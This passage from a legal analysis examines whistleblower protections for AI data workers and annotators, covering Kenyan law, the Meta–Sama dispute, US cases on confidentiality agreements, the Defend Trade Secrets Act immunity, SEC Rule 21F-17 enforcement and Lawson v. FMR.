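The timing partly supports the organisation's claim, because the pause followed directly from the newspapers' report. But Meta could have had a motive other than punishing workers. Its contractor's staff had described customers' private lives to the press, and a company worried about privacy might drop that contractor even if it believed everything they said. Only Meta's internal records would show its motive.

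The workers lost their jobs either way, and most whistleblower laws would be hard to apply because they are written for cases where an employer singles out an employee. Here Meta changed suppliers, and Sama, the supplier it dropped, then made a whole workforce redundant, including many people who had presumably never met a journalist. Sama could truthfully give the lost contract as its reason for the redundancies.

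A reviewer with a steady wage well above the alternatives has a strong reason to keep quiet, even if the NDA allows reporting. Vota describes a randomised study of 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to Sama's delivery centre later earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group, while training alone produced no measurable gain. Pay at the centre was about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

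### Which country's law protects the reviewer

The contract is usually the first place to check which country's law and courts apply. Motaung's contract stated that Kenyan law governed it and that both sides accepted the jurisdiction of the Kenyan courts. A reviewer with the same terms would defend a claim for breach of confidence in Nairobi, under Kenyan law. If the developer had also made the reviewer sign an agreement directly with it, as Apple does with some contingent workers, that agreement could name another country's law and courts.

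American law offers these reviewers little protection from dismissal. The National Labor Relations Act, on which Google's raters relied, does not generally cover work done abroad. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a US appeals court refused to apply a federal whistleblower law to an Argentine who had reported suspected fraud at the company's Latin American subsidiaries, because it would not assume that Congress had meant to regulate employment in other countries. A reviewer in Nairobi can still write to an American regulator, which may act on the information but cannot get the reviewer's job back.

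European data protection law protects Europeans who appear in the footage, wherever Meta sends it, but it does not give comparable job protection to workers who report misuse of that footage. The EU's whistleblower directive may not cover a vendor's employees in Kenya.

Reviewers therefore depend mainly on Kenyan law, which offers some protection even without a dedicated statute. Under the Employment Act of 2007, an employer cannot fairly dismiss a worker for complaining against it unless the complaint is irresponsible and unfounded. Compensation is normally limited to 12 months' pay. For Motaung, that would have been 720,000 shillings, or about $7,000 when Sama dismissed him. However, he has brought a constitutional claim, which gives the court wider powers.

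Section 16 of the Access to Information Act of 2016 goes further. It forbids penalising people, in employment or under a contract, for disclosing confidential information in the public interest, and it treats disclosure to a law enforcement agency or an appropriate public body as in the public interest. On its face, that could cover a freelancer who took the glasses footage to the data protection commissioner. But the Act is mainly about access to records, and the rulings in Motaung's case did not test section 16, so few reviewers would risk their wages by relying on it without a lawyer.

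Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives the commissioner power to investigate. It applies to companies established in Kenya that process personal data there, so it covered Sama even when the people filmed lived elsewhere. If Meta has no establishment in Kenya, the Act applies to it only when the people whose data it processes are in the country. The maximum administrative fine is five million shillings (about $39,000) or one per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The Act is meant to protect people whose data is misused, but it does not guarantee the job of an employee who reveals the misuse. A reviewer who copied a clip as proof might commit an offence under the Act.

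A dedicated whistleblower law could close some of these gaps. Kenyan politicians have debated one for more than a decade, but Parliament had not passed any of the drafts by late 2025. The drafts came largely from anti-corruption efforts, and Kenya's Bribery Act already protects people who report bribes. To help data workers, a new law would need to cover hazards and privacy failures as well as corruption, include the staff of private vendors, and address cases where a foreign client cancels the contract.

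A reviewer in the Philippines, another large outsourcing country, would find it even harder to take a complaint to a regulator. The country's Data Privacy Act of 2012 largely exempts personal information that a company lawfully collected from residents of other countries and sent to the Philippines for processing. A Filipino reviewer who saw the same footage of a European customer might therefore first have to show that Meta had collected it unlawfully in Europe, which a reviewer is in no position to know. Like Kenya, the Philippines had no general whistleblower law in 2025, although legislators had repeatedly proposed one.

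### Help from outside the law

Some organisations try to make reporting safer without waiting for new laws. Psst, a nonprofit that supports people in technology companies and governments, runs an encrypted "digital safe" where people can deposit what they know instead of taking it straight to a journalist or regulator. Psst looks for deposits about the same problem, so that people who would not come forward alone can do so together. Its lawyers can advise them on what they may disclose and to whom.

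This suits data work well, because each worker sees so little of the data. A reviewer who sees an unblurred face may assume that the software failed once, but separate reports from five reviewers would show a pattern. Talking to a lawyer first is also much less risky than talking to a reporter, since most legal systems protect confidential legal advice.

But a digital safe cannot cancel an NDA or stop a vendor from dismissing someone. It may hold a single report for a long time if nobody else makes one. Workers whose employer bans phones at their desks can deposit little more than what they remember. An adviser in London or New York would still need a Kenyan advocate to appear in a Nairobi court. Motaung had outside support, including from the British legal nonprofit Foxglove, and has still gone more than four years without a trial.

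### Whether a union would protect reporters better

Many worker organisers think individual whistleblower rights are the wrong place to start. These rights require one person to take the risk, and usually help only after the employer has retaliated. A union could raise the concern under its own name, negotiate a narrower confidentiality clause in advance and fund a challenge to a dismissal, which a moderator could not afford. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT organising in Nairobi over the harm their work does to them. Signatories of the open letter backing Motaung asked Meta and Sama to support unions as well as respect his right to speak.

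His case supports part of this argument. Sama could remove the organiser because his colleagues did not yet have a recognised union, and his individual claim has brought him no remedy so far. The 2023 group got a faster result, as a judge made interim orders to preserve the moderators' position three days after they filed their petition. But in September 2024 the Court of Appeal lifted orders that had kept Sama from making moderators redundant, partly because the orders had no end date, according to *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024).

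Motaung's dismissal also shows a weakness in the argument. Workers have to organise before they can bargain, and that is when an employer can most easily get rid of the leaders. Sama says it supports unionisation, but that does not help an organiser it has already fired. The leaders would need enforceable individual rights to keep their jobs until the union existed.

In the glasses case, even a strong union at Sama could not have made Meta renew the contract. It might have won more notice or better severance pay, but 1,108 people would still have been looking for work at the same time. Union members might also have had good reason to discourage a colleague from talking to journalists, because all of them could lose their jobs over a disclosure about one project. A worker whose colleagues oppose reporting a concern therefore needs a right to report it that does not depend on their support.

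Bargaining would protect workers who report concerns much better if the developer were a party to the agreement. After the Rana Plaza garment factory collapse in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with unions, although the brands did not employ the factory workers. The agreement gave workers a way to complain about dangers, and the brands agreed to keep buying from Bangladesh for the first two years. A similar agreement for data work could stop a developer from dropping a vendor because its staff had reported a fault.

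Organisers in Kenya are already trying to hold Meta accountable as the client. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for Meta's former data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It objected to a system in which workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work remains uninvolved, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). The contractor, Sama, is in liquidation and may soon have no money left to pay them.

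## When courts refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement

A vendor that sues a data worker for breaking a confidentiality agreement could lose, because US judges can refuse to enforce a contract when enforcing it would harm the public. How far they would go to protect a data worker is uncertain. The most useful cases involve workers at a defence contractor, a bank and an audit consultancy, and the results depended heavily on how much material the workers took and whom they gave it to.

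### Cafasso and the eleven gigabytes

Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, which supplies technology to the US military. Part of her job was to make sure the Army got its contractual rights to new inventions. In 2004 she came to believe that the company was dropping patent applications and telling the government too late for it to pursue the patents, so that the company could keep the inventions as trade secrets. She told her supervisor and asked for an internal audit, but none took place. A new president later closed her office in a reorganisation. He testified that he had known nothing of her complaints.

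In her last days at work in 2006, Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of company data. *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (2009), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, lists about 31,762 files in 1,862 folders, some of them ten years old. She had looked only at file names, and when one seemed relevant she "just grabbed the whole folder". The copied files included the company's confidential legal advice, trade secrets that appeared to belong to Lockheed Martin and Motorola, and a patent application under a national security secrecy order.

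General Dynamics sued Cafasso ten days after she left. She then brought her own case under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. She filed it before she or her lawyers had reviewed the files.

Cafasso lost on every point in the Ninth Circuit's *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). The appeal judges agreed that she had described "unsavory conduct" but no false claim for government money. They also found no evidence that the company's president had closed her office because of her complaints. Cafasso admitted that the files were confidential and did not dispute that taking them broke her agreement, but she asked the judges to excuse the breach because she was exposing fraud.

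The judges saw "some merit" in such an exception but did not decide whether to adopt one, because it could not have covered what she did. Anyone relying on it would have to show that removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the fraud claim. The judges reasoned that if taking everything were acceptable, no confidentiality agreement would bind an employee who later sued.

Cafasso said she feared that evidence would disappear, but she also testified that she was worried about two databases going out of use, not about the documents in them, and she copied a great deal from elsewhere. She spoke to an Army fraud adviser beforehand, but he did not ask her to take anything. A worker who had seen an order to delete records, or whom an investigator had asked for particular files, would have a much better argument.

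The trial court also made Cafasso pay $300,000 towards the company's legal fees, which she said would probably bankrupt her. In June 2011 it added $64,849.50 for the appeal, in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (2011). The Ninth Circuit took seriously the risk that such awards would deter other whistleblowers, but it was confident that they would "appreciate the difference" between paying for a failed fraud claim, which Cafasso did not have to do, and paying for a breach of contract. That seems optimistic, because a freelancer who has promised to cover the company's legal costs, as HumanSignal's workers do, is more likely to notice the size of the bill than the legal reason for it.

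### How judges weigh the two interests

The trial judge in Cafasso's case set out the usual test. An agreement may be unenforceable if enforcing it would damage a substantial public interest that outweighs the reasons for enforcement in the circumstances. The Supreme Court had used a similar test in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), which concerned a promise not to sue. This public policy doctrine is part of general contract law, so freelancers can invoke it as well as employees. However, it is only a defence, so workers cannot use it to recover work they have lost.

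A judge first checks whether the worker broke the agreement. The judge then identifies how refusing to enforce it could harm the company and how enforcing it could harm the public. Public policy usually has to come from a definite source, such as a statute that encourages people to report fraud, rather than from the judge's own sense of what is right. The judge also considers each disclosure separately, so a worker can be protected for sending a letter to a regulator but not for sending a copy to a friend.

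In *Erhart v BofI* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied this reasoning to Charles Erhart, a former internal auditor whom the bank BofI had sued for breaking his confidentiality agreement. According to Littler, an employment law firm, the judge gave real weight to the bank's arguments, including the freedom to make contracts, the protection of trade secrets and the privacy of customers' data. But she held that the policy of protecting whistleblowers "clearly outweighs" the interest in enforcing the agreement against his reports to federal regulators, as quoted in National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud*.

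Erhart's taking of documents was harder to excuse. He said he had been "very careful" and had chosen each one because it related to a specific allegation, according to Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures*. The judge accepted that whistleblowers often need documents to support their claims, and the bank had not shown that he took files indiscriminately. She left a jury to decide whether taking them was reasonably necessary, JD Supra reported.

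Erhart was careless with some of the information. Orrick's *Whistleblower’s Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017) notes that he emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, copied bank account details to a personal USB drive and opened some files on his girlfriend's computer. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California refused to rule in Erhart's favour on the contract claim without a trial, leaving it undecided more than four years after the litigation began.

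A statute or regulation can reduce this uncertainty for workers. For example, a US securities rule prohibits companies from using confidentiality agreements to impede reports to the securities regulator, and European Union law also limits NDAs. Without such a rule, a data worker learns whether the agreement was enforceable only after breaking it. HumanSignal's freelancers may not get a public answer even then, because most of their disputes go to confidential arbitration. An arbitrator can apply the public policy doctrine, but other workers could not rely on the decision.

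### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Congress provided firmer protection in 2016, though only against trade-secret claims. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, in section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, gives immunity to people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. They are protected from civil and criminal liability under both federal and state law. The immunity also covers including the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it out of public view.

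The worker need only suspect a violation, and does not lose the immunity by being wrong. The disclosure can reach the official indirectly, so a lawyer can pass it on. A letter written for a public hearing, like the one Ed Stackhouse sent to the Senate subcommittee, would be hard to describe as confidential.

Contractors and consultants count as employees under this section, so employers must tell them, as well as ordinary staff, about the immunity in any agreement governing trade secrets or other confidential information. The agreement can instead refer to a separate reporting policy. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from a worker it failed to notify.

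The ruling most useful to data workers came from a dispute over files belonging to FirstEnergy, an electricity company. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that FirstEnergy had hired to help it comply with financial reporting law. Like many data workers, he worked for a vendor and handled a client's confidential material. In 2020 prosecutors charged the speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives in a corruption scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. The two companies alleged that Pircio, whom Clearsulting had just dismissed, then downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files from a shared workspace, including some unrelated to his assignments. He gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

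Both companies sued him. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade-secret claims before the companies could gather further evidence. The companies had argued that Pircio might have had other motives, but the judge said even impure motives would not matter when nothing suggested he had shown the files to anyone except his lawyer and, through him, the government. The companies' own complaint included a letter from Pircio's lawyer confirming this.

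They also argued that the immunity covered disclosing secrets but not acquiring them. The judge rejected this too, because the immunity would then protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but not for obtaining it. The section does not excuse unlawful access to material, but the judge found that Pircio had misused access he already had, rather than hacking in. Someone who borrowed a colleague's password would be in a weaker position.

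The contract claim matters most to people who have signed an NDA. On its face, the immunity applies only to trade-secret law. But Pircio's employment agreement repeated the statutory wording, so the judge held that Clearsulting could not sue him for breach of contract over conduct that section 1833(b) protected. HumanSignal's and Apple's agreements also repeat the immunity, so their workers could argue that their contracts contain the same exception.

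A judge elsewhere could disagree, because one trial court's decision does not bind others. Pircio's victory was also incomplete, since the judge left any remaining contract claims to the state courts, along with Pircio's own claim that Clearsulting had fired him unlawfully.

Other defendants have not had the claims against them dismissed so early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), which the judge in Pircio's case discussed, security cameras had filmed an insurance company's employee leaving with boxes of documents at night and on weekends. He invoked the immunity, but the court would not dismiss the case because it could not tell whether he had given everything to his lawyer. A worker who goes to a lawyer first, and gives the material to nobody else, is much more likely to be able to prove that the immunity applies.

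The immunity might not have protected Cafasso even if it had existed in 2006. General Dynamics had also accused her of taking trade secrets, but it agreed to drop that claim if it won its contract claim. It could therefore get its injunction and fees without relying on trade-secret law.

### A danger that breaks no law

Much of what worries data workers may be legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, can help someone make a biological weapon. If the release breaks no law, an employee who takes the test results to the government has no suspected violation to report, so the trade-secret immunity does not apply.

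The public policy doctrine can also protect reports of lawful hazards, but that protection is uncertain. Cafasso and Erhart could both point to federal statutes that encourage people to report fraud. A worker who reports a lawful hazard would have to persuade a judge that some other policy, such as protecting public health, was strong enough to override the contract. HumanSignal's contractual exception is better for such a worker because it allows reports to a government agency whether or not anyone has broken the law.

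Sometimes the worker can reasonably suspect a violation even if no rule governs the answers themselves. For example, a company that advertises expert review of medical answers may be deceiving consumers if hurried generalists do the reviewing. The worker would be reporting the false advertising, with the dangerous answer as evidence. But the suspicion must be genuine, and the worker may have no grounds for it if the company has promised nothing about its checks.

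### An answer, a screenshot or a whole task set

Suppose an American annotator is rating a health chatbot that tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Her manager tells her to approve the answer. The developer advertises that doctors check its medical advice, but she suspects this is untrue. She decides to write in confidence to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising.

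She could simply describe the chatbot's answer and give the date, the project's code name and the instruction she received. This would probably still break her NDA, but she would have removed nothing, and both the recipient and the limited detail would count in her favour. The answer may not be a trade secret if any customer could obtain it. But the company could deny her account, so she would need to give the Commission enough detail to demand the right record.

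A court would find it harder to deny the public policy defence to an annotator who kept one screenshot. She might still break a second rule, against keeping project material; Cafasso's agreement had a similar ban on removing documents. But the screenshot would support a specific allegation, and she could argue that she needed it because the task disappears once she submits it. That argument would be stronger if she hid the user's name and sent the image only to her lawyer or the Commission. If she posted it online, she would lose the trade-secret immunity and weaken her public policy defence.

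Downloading the whole task set would put her much closer to Cafasso. The set might contain thousands of private conversations, another client's material and prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. She could fairly reply that she needs many bad answers to prove a pattern rather than a single mistake. But she could give the Commission a short selection or a list of task numbers showing where to find the pattern, and the Commission could demand the rest. The trade-secret immunity sets no limit on quantity, so it might still protect what she gave her lawyer if her only purpose was to report a violation. She could still face a contract claim over everything she did not need to take.

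### The case for confidentiality and the reply to it

Companies have good reasons to object even to well-intentioned copying. A developer's tasks and grading instructions can reveal how it improves its models. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced AI, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

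Private data and hazardous test material can do harm as soon as they leave a secure system, whatever the worker intends. Erhart's mother, who had no role in regulating banks, received an email full of customers' social security numbers. The files Cafasso took contained secrets belonging to other companies and to the government, none of which had any say in the matter. A vendor with thousands of remote workers cannot supervise each one's judgement about what is safe to copy, so it has a reasonable case for a simple rule against taking anything.

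A limited report to an authority puts little of this at risk. The annotator's description doesn't identify any user, and competitors never see it. Federal employees who unlawfully disclose trade secrets they receive through their work can face prosecution. LawAI suggests that an official reporting channel would ease some of the industry's security concerns, particularly if it were the only route the law protected. But protecting only that channel would leave workers with no other protected way to raise a concern if officials ignored their report.

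Secrecy also harms the public. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that outsiders struggle to examine many algorithms because they are proprietary, and includes whistleblower protection among the remedies. The case for confidentiality is strong against bulk downloads and careless publication, but weak against a confidential report of a fault that the company has decided not to fix. Such a report mainly threatens the company's ability to hide the fault from the people responsible for public safety.

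### How agreements silence people before anyone sues

LawAI notes that an NDA can be a powerful deterrent even when a court might well refuse to enforce it. Most people who stay silent never find out what a judge would have decided. This deterrent effect is difficult to measure because researchers cannot easily count what people choose not to say, but they can see whether workers become more outspoken when legislators restrict NDAs.

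*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies the effects of laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that prohibited employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. It analyses millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, and examines how the effects varied with the use of NDAs across industries.

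Average employer ratings fell by about 6 per cent, mostly because companies that already had poor ratings received lower ones, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons", while the "Pros" section stayed the same length. They also became less likely to hide details of their identity, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

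The laws followed the #MeToo movement, which could have made people more willing to discuss harassment whatever their contracts said. But negative information increased particularly in industries where NDAs were more common, as one would expect if the agreements had been deterring people from speaking. Courts could already refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce an agreement that concealed illegal conduct. If workers had been relying on that, the new laws should have had much less effect.

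An employer review is very different from a safety report. It is usually anonymous, discloses no client's data and concerns the workplace more than the product. In an earlier draft, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) found that work-related complaints to federal agencies also rose after the laws passed. Those complaints were about employment too, but they are closer to what a data worker might do because they went to authorities that could investigate.

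Two other studies are consistent with this. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies affected by such laws received more press coverage than comparable companies, and that the coverage became more negative. The increase came mainly from non-financial stories, particularly about legal issues and corporate social responsibility. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved after states limited NDAs. If that result holds up, employers fixed some safety problems because workers might otherwise have disclosed them.

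## Finance: the rule against gagging clauses and the cover for contractors

Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has forbidden companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. A worker who wants to write to the SEC can rely on that rule instead of hoping that a judge will put the public interest above the contract. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects the jobs of people who report fraud, including employees of a listed company's contractors. The SEC rule addresses a data worker's NDA, and section 806 addresses the fact that the employer is usually a vendor, but both apply only when the concern has something to do with investors.

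### The clause at KBR

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede" an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company breaks the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a communication.

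Two features of the wording help data workers. "No person" includes vendors and private companies as well as publicly traded ones. The individual being protected does not have to be an employee, so the rule also protects freelancers.

The SEC brought the first case over restrictive wording in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering firm in Houston. According to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. In it, KBR warned them that they could be disciplined or even fired if they discussed the matter without approval from its law department. KBR paid a penalty of $130,000, according to a case database at NYU.

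The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had stopped from coming forward, or of any attempt by KBR to enforce it. The outcome therefore surprised the law firm WilmerHale. It argued in *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* that an action "to impede" must be meant to impede, and the SEC had made no finding about KBR's intentions.

That is a fair reading of the words, but it would make the rule almost useless against standard forms. A vendor that copies a broad NDA from a template may never have thought about the SEC, but the NDA can still frighten workers into silence. KBR settled, so no court ruled on the argument in its case.

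KBR also agreed to try to contact US employees who had signed since August 2011 and tell them that the old wording no longer bound them, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Brings Enforcement Proceeding Relating to Confidentiality Agreements That May Stifle Whistleblowers*. Such a letter could matter more than the size of the penalty to someone who believes an NDA forbids every conversation. The clause had attracted attention partly by luck, because a judge in a separate fraud case had quoted almost identical wording. Few regulators will see a data worker's NDA unless somebody sends them a copy, and some workers don't have a copy to send.

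### Larger penalties, then fewer cases

In January 2024, J.P. Morgan paid $18 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, over secrecy terms in agreements with customers. According to National Law Review's *SEC's Record Sanction Against JP Morgan for Impeding Whistleblowing*, the bank regularly asked retail clients to sign a release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact it on their own initiative. An NDA that lets a data worker disclose information only when the law requires it could have the same defect, because nobody requires a worker to volunteer a concern.

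An exception for whistleblowers does not always make the rest of an agreement acceptable. The investment firm Two Sigma made departing staff declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had complained would have had to lie or reveal the complaint. The agreements allowed future reports, but the SEC did not think this fixed the problem, as A&O Shearman's *SEC Announces Settlement With Investment Advisory firm* explains.

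Two Sigma paid $90 million in January 2025 in a settlement that also covered other charges. The SEC found that the firm had recognised weaknesses in its investment models but waited until August 2023 to address them. This was a matter for the securities regulator because the firm used the models to manage clients' money.

Enforcement then slowed under a new chair. Of the SEC's cases in the 2025 financial year, which began in October 2024, 93 per cent came before Gary Gensler stepped down as chair on 20 January, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026). The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, compared with 583 two years earlier.

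The SEC still enforces the rule, however. Its *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) concerns severance agreements that about 148 people signed when they left the shoe retailer. The agreements allowed them to report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, and the agency again knew of nobody who had stayed silent. The penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

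Ervine (2026) notes in *SEC Enforcement* that Debevoise thinks the current commission may be less active on such cases but will still pursue clear violations. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) goes further, describing the SEC as over-enforcing the rule even while it brings fewer cases overall. A penalty of a thousand dollars per agreement would be very small for a large developer. But a company can avoid the penalty and the embarrassment by adding a paragraph to its standard contract, so even occasional enforcement may change what workers sign.

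HumanSignal's terms already contain such a paragraph. Outlier's guidelines do not, which looks riskier unless the platform's other terms supply one.

The rule has two gaps. It protects only communication with the SEC, so a company can still try to enforce its NDA against a worker who writes to a consumer or health regulator. Members of Congress have proposed a similar rule to protect AI safety reports. The SEC rule also gives a dismissed worker no claim for lost wages, because it is meant to let the SEC punish the company.

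### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply the rule to OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they filed a formal complaint in June and that a letter to SEC Chair Gary Gensler followed on 1 July, sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the press.

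In a letter to the SEC, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, 2024). They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained an NDA (Law360, *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*). OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

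The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had replied to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Grassley then asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and their outcomes. More than two years later, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the agreements. It usually keeps investigations confidential and can close one without saying so, so the lack of an announcement does not show whether it investigated.

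If OpenAI's agreements did contain the alleged waiver, the company was in much the same position as Foot Locker. It could not have defended itself by showing that nobody had enforced the clause or that it was a private company. The complaint concerned OpenAI's own employees, but a data worker could make the same complaint about a vendor.

### Lawson and the employees of contractors

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars public companies, and their contractors and subcontractors, from punishing "an employee" for reporting certain kinds of fraud, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). For years it was unclear whether the phrase covered only the public company's employees or the contractor's as well.

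The question reached the Supreme Court in a case about the Fidelity mutual funds, which had to file reports with the SEC but had no employees. Lexplug's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* explains that private companies managed the funds under contract. Jackie Hosang Lawson, a senior finance director at one of these companies, had raised concerns about how it accounted for the funds' costs. Jonathan Zang, who worked for another, had complained about alleged inaccuracies in a draft SEC filing. Both said they had lost their jobs in retaliation, according to the National Law Review. Their employers replied that section 806 did not protect them because they did not work for a public company.

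In March 2014 the Court ruled six to three for the two workers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started with the text and found nothing in it that limited protection to the public company's own staff. Hamilton and Waltemath, in *SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company's private contractors*, quote her conclusion that "a contractor may not retaliate against its own employee". Contractors can seldom dismiss their client's staff, so the ban on retaliation by contractors would have covered very little under the employers' reading.

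Ginsburg also considered why Congress had passed the Act, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron after an accounting fraud. JURIST's *Supreme Court extends whistleblower protection to private contractors* (2014) notes that the opinion referred to retaliation at both Enron and Arthur Andersen, its outside auditor. An auditor's employees can see that a client's accounts are false, but their own firm can dismiss them for pointing it out. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with her reading of the text but did not want to rely on legislators' intent.

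Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito, according to Willamette Law Online's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). She feared that the majority had turned a law about corporate fraud into one about almost any workplace. The statute also forbids retaliation by a public company's individual employees, so Sotomayor argued that the majority's reasoning would let a babysitter bring a federal claim against a parent who worked at the checkout of a publicly traded pet-shop chain.

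The majority thought such cases unlikely, and mentioned possible limits without ruling on them. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) describes two such limits. A contractor might be covered only if its contract runs for a significant period, and the worker's report might have to concern what the contractor does for the public company. The law firm Ogletree Deakins still expected more lawsuits, particularly against private companies.

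A vendor that spends months grading a developer's chatbot fits within both limits much more clearly than a babysitter does. But lower courts have taken the second limit seriously. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a contractor's employee reported that the contractor was overcharging its client, the drug company Merck. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim because Merck was the victim of the alleged fraud. A rater who reports that a vendor is faking quality checks and billing the developer for them might have the claim dismissed for the same reason, even if the fake checks leave the model giving dangerous answers.

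### What an annotator could report

Suppose that the annotator who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of painkiller works for a vendor, and that the developer is publicly traded. The developer tells investors in its annual report that doctors check the chatbot's medical answers. The annotator's instructions and her colleagues' qualifications suggest that this is untrue.

She has a good case under section 806, which covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, of breaches of SEC rules, and of breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. She needs a reasonable belief, not proof. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's review board let two workers who had reported colleagues for falsifying clinical-trial data proceed with their case. The board did not expect employees to establish every element of a fraud before reporting it.

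Her belief still has to be about deception. A dangerous answer is not a securities violation if the developer has said nothing false, however many people it might harm. Silence about a fault is not necessarily a violation either. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes an actual statement misleading. Workers therefore have less to report when a developer tells investors little about its safety checks.

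The statement must also matter to investors. A single bad answer would have a trivial effect on the finances of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors might care, though, if a review programme was mostly not carried out, especially if customers in medicine pay for the product because of that programme.

The annotator can take her concern to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone at her employer with authority to investigate. An email to the developer's safety team is less certain to be protected, because the team's members might not supervise her or work for her employer. Reports to the press are not protected. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper.

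Section 806 voids any agreement that waives these rights, and an arbitration clause she signed in advance does not keep her claim out of court. She must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If she wins, she can get reinstatement, back pay and compensation for her costs. The Supreme Court made winning somewhat easier in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), holding that a worker must show that the report contributed to the dismissal but need not show that the employer meant to retaliate.

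A freelancer's position is weaker because the statute protects "an employee". Labor Department regulations define the term loosely, as someone working for a company the law covers, so a platform worker could argue that they qualify. Lawson does not settle the question, because both workers in that case were ordinary employees of their firms.

Dodd-Frank contains another protection against retaliation, with better remedies, since workers can go straight to federal court and claim double back pay. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC, because that is how Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, could not claim because he had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, but the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC.

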